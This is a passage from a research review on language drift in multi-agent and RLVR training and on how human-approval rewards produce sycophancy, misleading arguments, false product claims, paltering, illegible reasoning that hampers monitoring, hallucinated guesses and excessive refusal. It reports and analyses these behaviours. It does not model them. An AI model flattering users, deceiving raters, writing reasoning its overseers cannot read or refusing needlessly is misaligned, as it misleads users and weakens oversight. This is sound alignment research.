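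Another experiment isolated pragmatic drift by limiting the speaker to captions that people had written for the target scene. When reward trained only the component that chose the caption, the speaker succeeded 88% of the time with its partner and 92% with people. When reward also changed both agents' vision networks, success rose to 96% with the partner but fell to 88% with people. The captions were ordinary English, so the agents must have been using them in a way that people did not understand.

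If the listener is frozen, the two agents can't develop a private language together. Lazaridou and colleagues retrained four of the speakers with a fixed listener that had learned from human captions. The success rate with people rose from 69% to 75% for the speaker with a KL penalty and from 81% to 86% for one of the frozen captioners, but fell slightly for the speaker that learned from captions and reward together. A speaker can still exploit odd language that a frozen listener tolerates, as Stöpler and colleagues' telegraphic summaries showed.

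### Negotiators and translators

In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) trained two agents to negotiate in English over how to divide some books, hats and balls. The full set was worth 10 points to each agent, but the agents valued the individual items differently. The agents first imitated 5,808 negotiations between people, then practised to earn more points. When both agents learned during practice, their language diverged from human language. Lewis and colleagues therefore kept one agent fixed and made one update on human dialogues after every four updates on reward.

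Practice raised the learning agent's average score against the imitating agent from 5.4 to 7.1 points. Against people, its score fell from 4.7 to 4.3 because the share of negotiations that ended in a deal fell from 77% to 67%. Its perplexity on human messages, roughly the number of equally likely words it was choosing among at each step, rose from 5.5 to 5.9.

These changes are weak evidence of drift, because an agent that bargains harder will say different things from a person even if its English is perfect. For example, some agents pretended to want an item that was worthless to them, then gave it up as a concession. Lewis and colleagues point out that a different strategy could explain the rise in perplexity.

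Drift is easier to measure when there is a correct English sentence to compare with. In *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019) therefore had one agent translate French picture captions into English and another translate that English into German. Both agents had already learned to translate using other texts. The first agent received more reward when the second gave a higher probability to the correct German sentence, and the second learned directly from the correct German.

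The table gives BLEU scores, which measure how closely a translation matches a human one on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Training | English | German |
|---|---|---|
| Before the game | 27.2 | 16.3 |
| Second agent only | 27.2 | 22.4 |
| Both agents, reward for German only | 12.4 | 24.5 |
| With a reward for matching the picture | 14.2 | 26.2 |
| With a reward for fluency | 21.6 | 26.9 |
| With both extra rewards | 23.7 | 27.9 |

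When the agents were rewarded only for the German, the German score rose by 8 points while the English score fell by more than half. The agents also tended to repeat words, so Lee and colleagues had to keep the English sentences from becoming longer than the French ones.

The fluency reward was the probability that a language model assigned to the English sentence. It restored much of the English, but an unrelated sentence earns the same reward as a correct translation if it is equally fluent. Lee and colleagues give the example of an agent that has to convey "2 elephants and 1 lion" but could satisfy this reward with "democracy is a political system". In the actual game, "an old man" became "an old teaching".

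The other reward addressed meaning by scoring how well the English matched the captioned picture. It helped little alone but added 2 points to the English score when combined with the fluency reward. The gain fell to just over 1 point when the language model had been trained on picture captions and so already favoured sentences about visible things. This remedy needs a picture for each sentence and a model that can match the two, so it is hard to use for abstract subjects.

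Both extra rewards also improved the German, even though they restricted what the first agent could say. The second agent had learned to translate from English, so it probably benefited from receiving English.

### Going back to human examples

Lewis and colleagues' updates on human dialogues are an example of supervised self-play, in which the learner alternates or combines imitation of human examples with practice for reward. Lowe, Gupta and colleagues (2020) use this term in *On the interaction between supervision and self-play in emergent communication*. The intended language must both fit the examples and earn a high reward, so using imitation and practice together rules out more wrong languages than using either alone.

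Lowe and colleagues found that using all the examples before any practice worked best. In one small test, the examples covered only four words. When agents studied them first, later practice led them to use some other words sensibly too. Agents that practiced first had already developed their own code by the time they saw the examples, which corrected only those four words.

Agents trained with both examples and reward can still vary. Fifty agents trained the same way from different random starting points often disagreed about the same image. Training a population of agents and combining what they had learned into a single student improved results in the image game, but it required training the whole population as well as the student.

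If practice continues for long, one early round of imitation may not be enough. Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, developed a method that needs no further human examples after the start:

1. Copy the current agent, the student, to make a teacher.
2. Train the teacher for a short time on the task.
3. Have the teacher produce messages for many situations.
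4. Train the student to imitate those messages, then start again with the improved student.

The idea comes from research on how languages change as each generation learns from the last. A learner that sees a limited sample picks up regular patterns more easily than exceptions, so the student should gain the teacher's improvement at the task without picking up all of its new quirks. Consistent with this, a language model usually assigned a higher probability to the student's English than to the teacher's.

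Lu and colleagues tested seeded iterated learning in the translation game. They trained the first agent with gradients passed back from the second instead of a policy gradient, and its English still drifted, so drift does not come from one particular training method. Without any protection, the German score rose by 11.3 points and the English score fell by 10.2. With seeded iterated learning, the German score rose by 12.6 points and the English score stayed about the same.

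Supervised self-play had a less favourable trade-off. The English drifted when the human examples had a low weight. Higher weights kept it stable, but the German then scored 0.9 to 3.6 points lower than with seeded iterated learning.

Seeded iterated learning takes extra time because every round includes producing messages and imitating them. If the teacher practises too briefly, it has little to pass on, and if it practises too long, its language has already drifted. The method also has to continue for as long as the agents practise. When Lu and colleagues stopped it partway through, the English score soon dropped sharply.

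A follow-up paper, *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020), found a weakness in each approach. Supervised self-play preserved English for about 150,000 steps and then suddenly failed, at around the time the updates from reward and from human text began to pull the network in opposite directions. Seeded iterated learning avoided this collapse, but its agents gave lower probabilities to human translations. Adding human examples to the teacher's practice prevented the collapse and produced the highest English score, though supervised self-play was better at predicting human translations.

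### One listener for several tasks

Jacob and colleagues address this drift by having the same listener take part in several tasks. Suppose the executor from the button game also plays a second version in which the triangle needs blue and the square needs red. This version has its own instructor, which starts with the same habits as the first, so it names the right button 80% of the time, while the first instructor does so 20% of the time in the original game. Their initial effects on the executor cancel out. Both instructors then learn to use English because the executor already obeys 70% of the time, and as their instructions improve, the executor learns to obey more often.

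Jacob and colleagues prove that the executor never drifts in this game if it starts above 50% and the instructors start out alike. The proof covers only very simple agents, each with a single adjustable probability.

Another test of the method used a computer strategy game. An instructor chose from 500 common human instructions, such as an order to build a certain kind of soldier, and an executor controlled the units. The instructions were fixed sentences, so their grammar could not drift, but the executor could start to misinterpret them. Reward sometimes encouraged this because spearmen were slightly stronger than swordsmen, and an executor that built spearmen when told to build swordsmen could win more often.

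Jacob and colleagues trained one executor on three versions of the rules, each with its own instructor, and another on the original version only. They then paired each executor with an instructor that had only imitated people. The first executor won 61% of its games and the second won 48%. The first was also less likely to build the wrong unit. Its probabilities of doing so, summed across all unit types, came to 1.98, compared with 2.98 for the second.

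However, the first executor had played three times as many games in total. When the second played that many games under the original rules alone, it won 59% of its games with the same unfamiliar instructor and was 2 to 4 points behind the first with three others. With its own instructor, it won 87% of games, compared with 77% for the first, which had divided its games among three versions. Multitask training therefore made the executor somewhat better with new partners but worse at its main task.

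### Reasoning text that earns no reward

Reasoning models write out their working, or chain of thought, before they answer. RLVR typically rewards only the answer, so the working, like the English in the translation game, affects the reward only through what comes after it.

Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, describe several signs of drift in models rewarded only for results. DeepSeek reported in 2025 that the written reasoning of its model R1-Zero was hard to read and switched between English and Chinese. A penalty for mixing languages made the text more readable but reduced performance. Sullivan and Koller add that it is unclear how far such mixing counts as drift, since bilingual people also switch languages.

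Sullivan and Koller also cite a 2025 paper by Jose, *Reasoning models sometimes output illegible chains of thought*. Jose found passages that looked like nonsense within otherwise valid reasoning, and removing them considerably reduced performance. Sullivan and Koller take this to mean that the model could still use the text. That is plausible, but a model may also do worse because text with missing pieces is unfamiliar to it. Replacing the passages with other nonsense of the same length would better test whether their content mattered.

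Developers read a model's written reasoning to find out what it intends to do, so it matters for safety that they can understand it. They could misunderstand even a fluent text if its words no longer have their usual meanings.

### Three theorems and a reading test

Sullivan and Koller define drift as the KL divergence from human language to the model's language, averaged over prompts. It covers the working and the answer together. They prove three theorems:

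1. Training that rewards only final answers places no upper limit on drift.
2. Supervised fine-tuning on a fixed set of examples does place an upper limit on it.
3. For any limit on drift, some looser limit allows a higher reward.

The first theorem holds because a model could increasingly write the working a person would be least likely to write, yet still end with the right answer. Its reward would never fall, while its drift would grow without limit. The second theorem holds because a fine-tuned model must fit its examples at least as well as it did at the start, which it could not do if it gave their sentences almost no probability.

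These theorems describe how much drift training allows, which may differ greatly from how much occurs. The limit on supervised drift could be very high, and Sullivan and Koller accept that a supervised model may drift further in practice than one trained with RLVR. They suggest that RLVR causes drift mainly when a model has to learn new behaviour to solve a task, and causes little when the model could already solve it.

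To test this, Sullivan and Koller trained small versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen (1 to 1.5 billion parameters) on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. They trained each model five times with RLVR and five times on written solutions. They then cut off the model's working at ten points, from the beginning to 90% of the way through. Three other language models read the part before each cut, without seeing the question, and guessed the answer the model had gone on to give. Working counted as more legible if the readers guessed this answer more often, whether or not it was correct.

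The legibility score is the area under the curve of differences between the two kinds of training. A negative score means the working was harder to follow after RLVR.

| Model | Accuracy after RLVR | Accuracy after supervised training | Legibility difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 23% | 32% | −0.24 |
| Gemma | 12% | 24% | −0.17 |
| Qwen | 79% | 63% | +0.02 |

The scores changed little when Sullivan and Koller compared versions with similar accuracy. They attribute Qwen's result to its ability before training. Qwen already answered about 61% of the problems correctly, but it often continued with a new question instead of stopping, so much of what it had to learn was when to stop. Llama and Gemma could solve very few problems at first, which fits this explanation. However, Qwen was the only model that could already do the task, and it differed from the other two in other ways.

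The test also measures how early the answer becomes predictable, which is not quite the same as legibility. If a model restates every fact before calculating, its answer becomes predictable later, even if every sentence is clear. Some of the RLVR samples do this, and most are readable English. One uses "the total cost of the dog" to mean the $100 price of grooming it, which could be a change of meaning or an ordinary mistake.

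In a further test, the readers were other copies of the same model, trained the same way from different random starts. For Llama and Gemma, the RLVR working was also harder for these copies to follow than the supervised working. This suggests that each run developed its own habits, and that training a second model the same way would not reliably produce a good monitor.

### Does limiting drift have to limit reward?

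The third theorem is the most worrying, because Sullivan and Koller take it to suggest that developers cannot keep reasoning readable without making models less capable. The proof, however, depends on the model's answers. A model earns the highest reward by always giving the answer most likely to be correct, while people have some chance of giving a different one. As the model's probability of giving any other answer approaches zero, its KL divergence from human language grows without limit.

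Suppose that people answer a question correctly half the time. A model writes exactly the same working as they do, with the same probabilities, but then gives the right answer 99% of the time. Its drift is

0.5 × ln(0.5/0.99) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.01) ≈ 1.6 nats,

where a nat is the unit of KL divergence when the logarithms are natural. At 99.9% accuracy the drift is about 2.8 nats. The working is as readable as before, so the theorem doesn't by itself imply that better models must write unreadable reasoning.

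Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the drift can occur entirely in the answers, but argue that it is still language drift. On a problem that people usually get wrong, most of the working they write leads to a wrong answer. If a model wrote the same working and then answered correctly, its words could not mean what they mean to people.

This is a reasonable objection to the example, but a model can also drift by writing clear and correct working more often than people do. Suppose that 1% of people solve a problem with such working, and a model learns to write it 99% of the time. The model's measured drift from human language is about 4.5 nats, although a person could follow every step.

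A drift measure based on how much probability a model gives to human-written text can also give a low score to a model that produces unreadable text. A model that writes like a person half the time and produces gibberish the other half has a drift of only about 0.7 nats, because the probability it gives to human-written text has only halved. The KL penalty in RLHF would penalise the gibberish heavily, because it depends on how much probability the original model gives to the trained model's output.

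Whether readable reasoning reduces accuracy therefore has to be tested by experiment, and the results so far are mixed. DeepSeek's penalty for mixing languages reduced performance, but in the translation game, rewards that kept the English closer to normal also improved the German. The theorem concerns the highest reward any model could reach. Real training stops short of that, and restricting a learner's language may help it find a better solution in the time it has.

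Sullivan and Koller did not test the third theorem experimentally, but plan to in a later version. They note that they used only small models and one set of problems, and that the drift they observed was much milder than the worst examples from leading models. A direct test would be to train the same model with increasingly strong rewards for readable working, have people judge the working, and compare their judgements with the model's accuracy.

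## Does rewarding human approval make a speaker accurate?

Rewarding approval can make a language model more accurate if the people who judge its answers can tell which ones are right. If they can't, or if they prefer answers that agree with them, the same training can make wrong answers more common or more convincing. Experiments have produced both outcomes, though one of the best-known studies of the harmful outcome had serious flaws.

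InstructGPT, the assistant that OpenAI made from GPT-3, was an early success. OpenAI reported in 2022 that people preferred its answers to GPT-3's and that it made up facts less often, though its training on example replies probably contributed too.

### How a slight preference can take over

Suppose a model can answer a question in two ways, with a confident wrong answer or a hedged right one, and raters prefer the wrong one 60% of the time. The standard preference formula in RLHF, known as the Bradley–Terry model, then gives

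0.6 = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_wrong − r_right)),

so the wrong answer's reward is higher by ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5, or about 0.41.

The best policy under a KL penalty multiplies each answer's probability by exp(reward/β), so it multiplies the odds of the wrong answer by exp(0.41/β). With β = 0.1, the odds rise about 58-fold, so a model that gave the wrong answer 5% of the time before training would give it about 75% of the time afterwards. With β = 1, it would give the wrong answer only 7% of the time.

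Training on approval can go wrong in three ways. Raters may prefer the worse answer (rater error), the reward model may mispredict what raters prefer (reward-model error), and training may push the policy too far towards a high score (optimisation pressure). In this example the reward model predicts the raters perfectly, so a better reward model wouldn't help. The harm comes from the raters' slight preference for the worse answer and the weak penalty that lets training magnify it.

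Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse this process for sycophancy, which they define as endorsing a user's false belief. They prove that training makes a model more sycophantic on a question exactly when the answers that endorse the belief have a higher average value of exp(reward/β) than the answers that correct it. Because of the exponential, a weaker penalty β gives more weight to the highest-scoring answers.

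For example, suppose a model endorses a certain false belief half the time and corrects it the other half. Each correction scores 0. Four in five endorsements are polite, and raters prefer them to a correction 60% of the time, so they score 0.41. The rest are so blatant that raters prefer a correction 99% of the time, so they score −4.6. On average, endorsements score about 0.6 less than corrections, so the reward seems to favour correction.

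| Strength of penalty (β) | Endorsements after training |
|---|---|
| 10 | 49% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 0.1 | 98% |

Under strong pressure, the model stops giving the blatant endorsements and almost always gives the polite ones. Comparing the average reward for each type of answer would not have predicted this.

The theorem also shows that the size of the effect depends on the starting model. If that model almost never endorses a particular false belief, training has very little to amplify.

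### Over-optimising a reward model

Even if raters are reliable, a reward model learns from a limited number of comparisons and will get some of their preferences wrong. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) isolated this problem by replacing people with a "gold" reward model, whose scores they treated as the truth. The gold model labelled pairs of answers, and a second, proxy reward model learned from those labels. Optimising answers for the proxy's score eventually lowered their gold score, an effect the paper calls over-optimisation.

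Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, give the formula for this curve:

gold score = d × (a − b ln d),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and a and b depend on the size of the reward model and its training data. The score peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and returns to its starting level at d = e^(a/b), which is e times as far. Since d is a square root, the whole gain has disappeared by the time the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak.

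The gold model's scores define what is good, so they contain no rater error. The decline therefore comes from errors in the proxy and from training that exploits them. Any mistakes by real raters would be an additional source of error.

DPO has the same problem, even though it has no separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues used GPT-4's preferences to measure quality and found that the same formula fitted the results of DPO and similar methods.

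A preference for long answers is a familiar example. In 2023, Singhal and colleagues trained a language model using a reward model that had learned from people's votes on StackExchange. According to *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), the language model's answers became longer and worse. A reward model may learn to reward length itself because length is easy to detect and longer answers are often better, since they cover more.

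Rafailov and colleagues found that smaller models, and those with less room to depart from their starting policy, relied more on simple features such as length. Correcting for length did not stop over-optimisation and may have made it worse. Developers who remove one known flaw may push the policy towards others.

### Does approval teach flattery?

In 2023, Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in five AI assistants. They also found that people and reward models often preferred a well-written sycophantic answer, and that raters were more likely to choose answers that matched the user's beliefs, even after the analysis adjusted for truthfulness. Many researchers concluded that training on preferences was the main cause of sycophancy, but work from 2026 suggests that it is one of several causes.

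Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three collections of human preferences. A language model graded how agreeable each answer was and judged whether the user's claim was valid, since agreeing with a valid claim is not a fault. Its judgements matched people's on 92% of 299 test examples. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often people preferred the more agreeable answer than the less agreeable one.

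| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (paid raters) | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena (users) | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment (raters in five countries) | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe the overall preference for agreement as weak, and much of it occurs where agreement is appropriate. The one clear rater error was in how Chatbot Arena's users responded to invalid moral claims, such as a bad justification for how someone had treated a friend.

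A weak preference may still be harmful. Excluding ties, raters in HH-RLHF preferred the more agreeable answer 59% of the time, close to the 60% in the worked example. Most of this may reflect sensible agreement with valid claims, but Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that a model could learn a broader link between agreement and reward from such data. This would be a reward-model error, because the raters had good reasons for their choices.

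Shapira and colleagues measured how often reward models give higher scores to answers that agree with a false belief. They used factual questions that included a user's wrong suggestion, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each question, a language model wrote 64 answers that accepted the suggestion and 64 that corrected it, and publicly available reward models scored the answers. The answers that accepted the error scored higher on average than the corrections on roughly 30–40% of the questions.

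They then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more answers made sycophancy more common on questions where agreement earned a higher reward. On the rest, which were most of the questions, it made sycophancy less common and favoured truthful answers.

### When does sycophancy appear?

If preference training were the main cause of sycophancy, models should become much more sycophantic during that stage. Yang, Zehr and colleagues tested this in *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), using three open models (SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3) whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. The study measured how often each copy gave up a correct answer when a user objected, agreed with a user's stated opinion, or was too accommodating when giving personal advice. The table shows averages across the three models.

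| Type of sycophancy | Text prediction only | After example replies | After preferences | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giving up a correct answer | 68% | 55% | 52% | 52% |
| Agreeing with an opinion | 72% | 85% | 89% | 93% |
| Accommodating advice | 47% | 78% | 79% | 78% |

Most of the sycophancy was present before preference training began. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. The biggest increases came from training models to imitate example replies, and even models trained only to predict text often gave in to users.

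This is strong evidence that preference training alone is not to blame, but human approval may still matter. These models learned from preferences through DPO or a related method, so the study didn't test PPO with a separate reward model. Shapira and colleagues compared a model before and after PPO and found it more sycophantic afterwards. The example replies may also reflect earlier approval training, because developers often use replies written by existing models. A new model could then learn to flatter by imitating them.

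Rewarding correct answers didn't remove the problem either. After preference training, OLMo 3 was trained with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), and its rate of agreement with users' opinions rose from 82% to 94%. RLVR rewards a model for solving problems with checkable answers, which doesn't directly discourage it from agreeing with users about politics.

Models can also become more agreeable without further training. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a user's profile just before that user's message, inappropriate agreement rose by 7 percentage points. Replacing human raters with a language model doesn't guarantee less flattery either. In another experiment, the researchers used a language model as the rater and told it to value qualities such as empathy and social harmony. A small model trained on its scores agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points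 more often than one trained with instructions that played down those qualities. The researchers had chosen these qualities because they seemed likely to cause sycophancy, and randomly selected qualities had mixed effects.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

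OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes ChatGPT's sycophancy to a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial. One was a new reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI thinks the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In an earlier post, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

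In OpenAI's early assessment, users' ratings sometimes favoured agreeable answers, and the new balance of rewards gave those ratings too much influence. OpenAI did not report how much each change had contributed.

Trials before the release did not reveal the problem because they relied on the same kind of approval. The small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the model. It has since said it will treat such problems as a reason to block a release.

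### Errors that raters cannot catch

Raters may also approve a wrong answer because checking it would take too long. Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF makes this more likely. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a story and argued for its choice. In the other, a model wrote a program to solve a problem. Thirty-five people judged the answers about stories, with three minutes for each, and ten students judged the programs, with ten minutes for each.

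They used two reward models for the stories, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two simplest tests in the dataset, because raters in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own. The last two columns show how often raters approved a wrong answer.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
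|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, specific reward | 6 points | 41% | 65% |
| Stories, general reward | 9 points | 47% | 70% |
| Programs | 14 points | 30% | 48% |

Approval went up, but correctness hardly improved. The trained story model argued more consistently for its wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read. In one example, its program passed every test the rater had written but only 27% of the full set, compared with 58% for the program written before RLHF.

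Rater error was almost inevitable on the stories, which averaged about 5,000 tokens, far more than most people can read in three minutes. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the experiment's training code had also cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the questions became impossible to answer. The reward models received the question, the options and the argument, but not the story.

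Without the complete story, the policy usually couldn't work out the right answer, and the reward couldn't depend on what the story said, so training could only make the arguments more persuasive. Chandna and colleagues repeated the experiment with the general reward model, but gave the complete story to both the policy and the reward model. They also switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1 and let the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training.

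When they kept the other changes but shortened the stories again and hid them from the reward model, accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the full stories accounts for most of the improvement. But even with the shortened stories, accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, unlike in the original result. The newer model or one of the other changes must explain that difference.

Chandna and colleagues neither asked people to judge the new answers nor retrained the programming model. But they found that about a third of the programming problems had also lost part of their text, and that a tight length limit might have encouraged dense, unreadable code.

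The raters in the original study approved more wrong answers, so the study still shows what can happen when a model learns from approval that has no connection to the facts. It provides little evidence about how often ordinary RLHF has this effect. The corrected experiment is good evidence that rewarding approval can help a model become accurate, because a reward model that had learned only general human preferences helped a model find the right answers once both had the information they needed.

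### Indifference to the truth

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, studied models that had the relevant information but did not report it. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt defined bullshit as speech produced without regard for whether it is true. In the main experiment, a model acted as a shopping assistant, and a customer asked for a product with a certain feature. The assistant's information showed that the cheapest product had the feature, showed that it lacked the feature, or did not mention the feature. RLHF had trained the model to satisfy customers immediately.

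The table shows how often a version of Llama 3 claimed that the product had the feature.

| The assistant's information | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Has the feature | 88% | 98% |
| Not stated | 21% | 85% |
| Lacks the feature | 12% | 68% |

Satisfaction also increased, and more than 80% of the trained model's responses received the top rating. Raters gave their ratings before the customer could find out whether the claim was true, so a false promise could be rated as highly as a true one. The design made this rater error unavoidable, and training exploited it thoroughly.

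The model did not seem to have lost the information. Liang and colleagues asked it separate multiple-choice questions and used the probabilities of its answers to estimate what it "believed". They then calculated

Bullshit Index = 1 − |correlation between belief and claim|.

An index of 0 means that a model's beliefs fully determine its claims, and an index of 1 means that the two are unrelated. Suppose a model gives half of a set of statements a 90% probability of being true and the other half 10%. If it asserts only the likely ones, the correlation is 1 and the index is 0. If it also asserts 80% of the unlikely ones, the correlation falls to 0.33 and the index rises to 0.67. A model that always claimed the opposite of what it believed would also have an index of 0, because its claims would still depend entirely on its beliefs.

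RLHF raised the index by 0.285. The trained model also paltered more, meaning that it said true things in order to mislead, such as praising a fund's past returns without mentioning its risks. The estimated damage paltering did to customers' decisions rose from 0.49 to 0.89 on the study's scale.

These results are more convincing for factual claims about products than for misleading style. Each product had a table of features, which gave a definite answer to compare with the model's claim. People hardly agreed on which texts contained paltering or empty rhetoric, although a language model's labels matched the majority view fairly well. The effects were also much smaller outside the shopping task. On a broader set of 2,400 scenarios, the four kinds of misleading language that Liang and colleagues tracked increased by only 8 to 10 percentage points.

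### Reporting the facts or reporting a rater's beliefs

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) describe an ambiguity behind many of these failures. They imagine a system that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show. Some actions would tamper with the cameras so that the pictures looked fine whatever had happened. The system may have worked out that someone will steal a diamond and leave a convincing picture of it in front of the camera. Its developers want to train it to answer "Is the diamond still there?"

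They can train it on simple cases where people know the answer, but two strategies would succeed. A direct translator reports what the system has worked out about the diamond. A human simulator reports what a person would conclude from the video. Their answers are the same whenever the person would be right, so both earn the same reward in those cases. Their answers differ when the diamond is gone but the camera still shows a picture of it.

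If raters sometimes make mistakes, the reward favours the human simulator over the direct translator. Suppose the raters are right about 980 of 1,000 training questions. A direct translator agrees with them 980 times, while a perfect human simulator agrees with them all 1,000 times. More training data from the same raters would only make the difference clearer.

A chatbot can likewise earn approval by saying what is true or by saying what the rater will find convincing. The trained shopping assistant behaved more like a human simulator, since it told customers what would please them even when this contradicted its information. But none of these experiments shows that a model contained a simulation of its raters. The shopping assistant, for example, could have learned a much simpler habit, such as always claiming that a product has the requested feature.

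In a contest for ways to get an AI system to report what it knows, one proposal was to reward a reporter for answers that depend on the predictor's internal state, because a reporter that simulates a human could otherwise answer from the video alone. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample. The reporter could use the internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among the stories that a person would find consistent with the video. Its answers would then vary with the state without revealing what the system knew.

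### Better raters and better test cases

The simplest remedy is to give raters more information. *RLHS* (2025), by some of the same researchers as *Machine Bullshit*, showed evaluators a simulated outcome before asking for a rating, so a customer would find out whether the product really had the feature. Across three advice tasks and in experiments with people, models trained this way gave more useful help than models trained on immediate reactions, and satisfaction remained high. This works only if the simulation shows the consequences that matter, and the effects of some bad advice take years to appear.

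Changing who rates the answers may also help. People who rate answers to their own questions may share the mistaken beliefs in those questions. Shapira and colleagues therefore predict, but have not tested, that models will become less sycophantic if different people write the questions and rate the answers.

Other researchers have used language models to help raters by splitting a task into parts, writing test cases, criticising an answer or debating both sides of it. This seems particularly promising for programs, because more varied tests would have caught many of the errors that raters missed. But Wen and colleagues point out that most of this research has not tested raters on subtle, misleading errors. Raters who get better at spotting obvious mistakes could still reward answers that contain subtle ones.

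Better information changes which questions distinguish a direct translator from a human simulator. If experts corrected the 20 wrong labels in the earlier example, the translator would match all 1,000 labels and a simulator of an ordinary rater would match only 980. A simulator of the experts would still match every label, but it would fail on questions that the experts got wrong. Developers therefore need examples where a convincing answer is known to be false, including errors that an informed person would normally miss. Experiments by Wen and colleagues support this approach: when they rewarded correct answers directly, accuracy improved and the remaining errors misled people far less often.

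Methods for detecting deception inside a model are less reliable. Wen and colleagues tried one that was almost perfect at spotting faulty programs from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write them. It did little better than chance on the Wen team's own programming model.

Developers could also penalize a model during training whenever it endorses a false belief. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest such penalty that stops training from increasing sycophancy, while keeping the policy as close as possible to the one ordinary RLHF would produce. In an earlier experiment by Papadatos and Freedman, subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward made the highest-scoring answers less sycophantic. But the penalty should apply only when the user is wrong, so developers need a reliable way to detect agreement and an independent source of the right answer, and human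 approval provides neither.

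## Which rewards make accurate speech the best policy?

A reward favours accurate speech if a confident error scores worse than an admission of doubt. Developers can penalise wrong answers more heavily than "I don't know", or have the model state how likely it is to be right and score that number as well. Scoring confidence has made models much better at judging their own answers, often with little loss of accuracy. But some very similar rewards teach models to refuse too often or to answer wrongly on purpose. All of these methods also require a way to check the answer.

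### Why guessing pays

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, trace many confident falsehoods to the way tests grade language models. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A guess with a 5% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.05, which is still higher than the 0 for "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined grade this way. RLVR usually scores answers the same way, so it also rewards guessing during training.

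The follow-up paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), gives an example from SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answers slightly more of these questions correctly than GPT-5-mini, but it also gets over three quarters of them wrong, while GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors because it often abstains. In another experiment, four leading models answered each question twice and abstained if their answers disagreed. The method reduced errors in all four models but also reduced accuracy, so a developer who competes on accuracy has a reason not to use it.

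The remedy is to make errors cost something. Suppose we want a model to answer only when its chance of being right is above some threshold t. A right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0, and an error costs t/(1 − t). If the model has a probability p of being right, the expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is positive only when p is greater than t. With t = 0.75, an error costs 3 points. An answer held at 40% confidence then has an expected score of 0.4 − 0.6 × 3 = −1.4, so the model should abstain. At 80% confidence the expected score is 0.2, so it should answer.

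The right threshold depends on the situation, since inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the weight limit of a lift. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose stating the penalty in the question, so that the same model can guess in a quiz and abstain when errors are harmful. When the scoring was stated, GPT-5-mini became more accurate than o4-mini, presumably because it guessed when wrong answers carried no penalty.

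### Training a model to say "I don't know"

*TruthRL* (2025) used a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for an error, which corresponds to a threshold of 50%. It trained models with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). As in Cook and colleagues' maths conversations, this reinforces attempts that earn more than the average for the same question. If one answer is wrong and another is "I don't know", a reward for correctness alone gives both 0, so the model learns nothing from comparing them, whereas the three-way reward favours "I don't know". During training, abstention fell almost to zero with the reward for correctness but continued with the three-way reward. *TIAR* (2026), a later paper on abstention, reports that three-way rewards reduced hallucination rates by 19.1%.

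The same comparison can lead to excessive refusal. Suppose a model tries a hard question eight times, gives six wrong answers and says "I don't know" twice. The average reward is −0.75, so abstaining scores 0.75 above average and training reinforces it. This happens even if the model would have found the right answer with more attempts. *KARL* (2026) found that groups of attempts that contain only errors and abstentions dominate early training and push models into an "abstention trap", where accuracy stops improving or falls.

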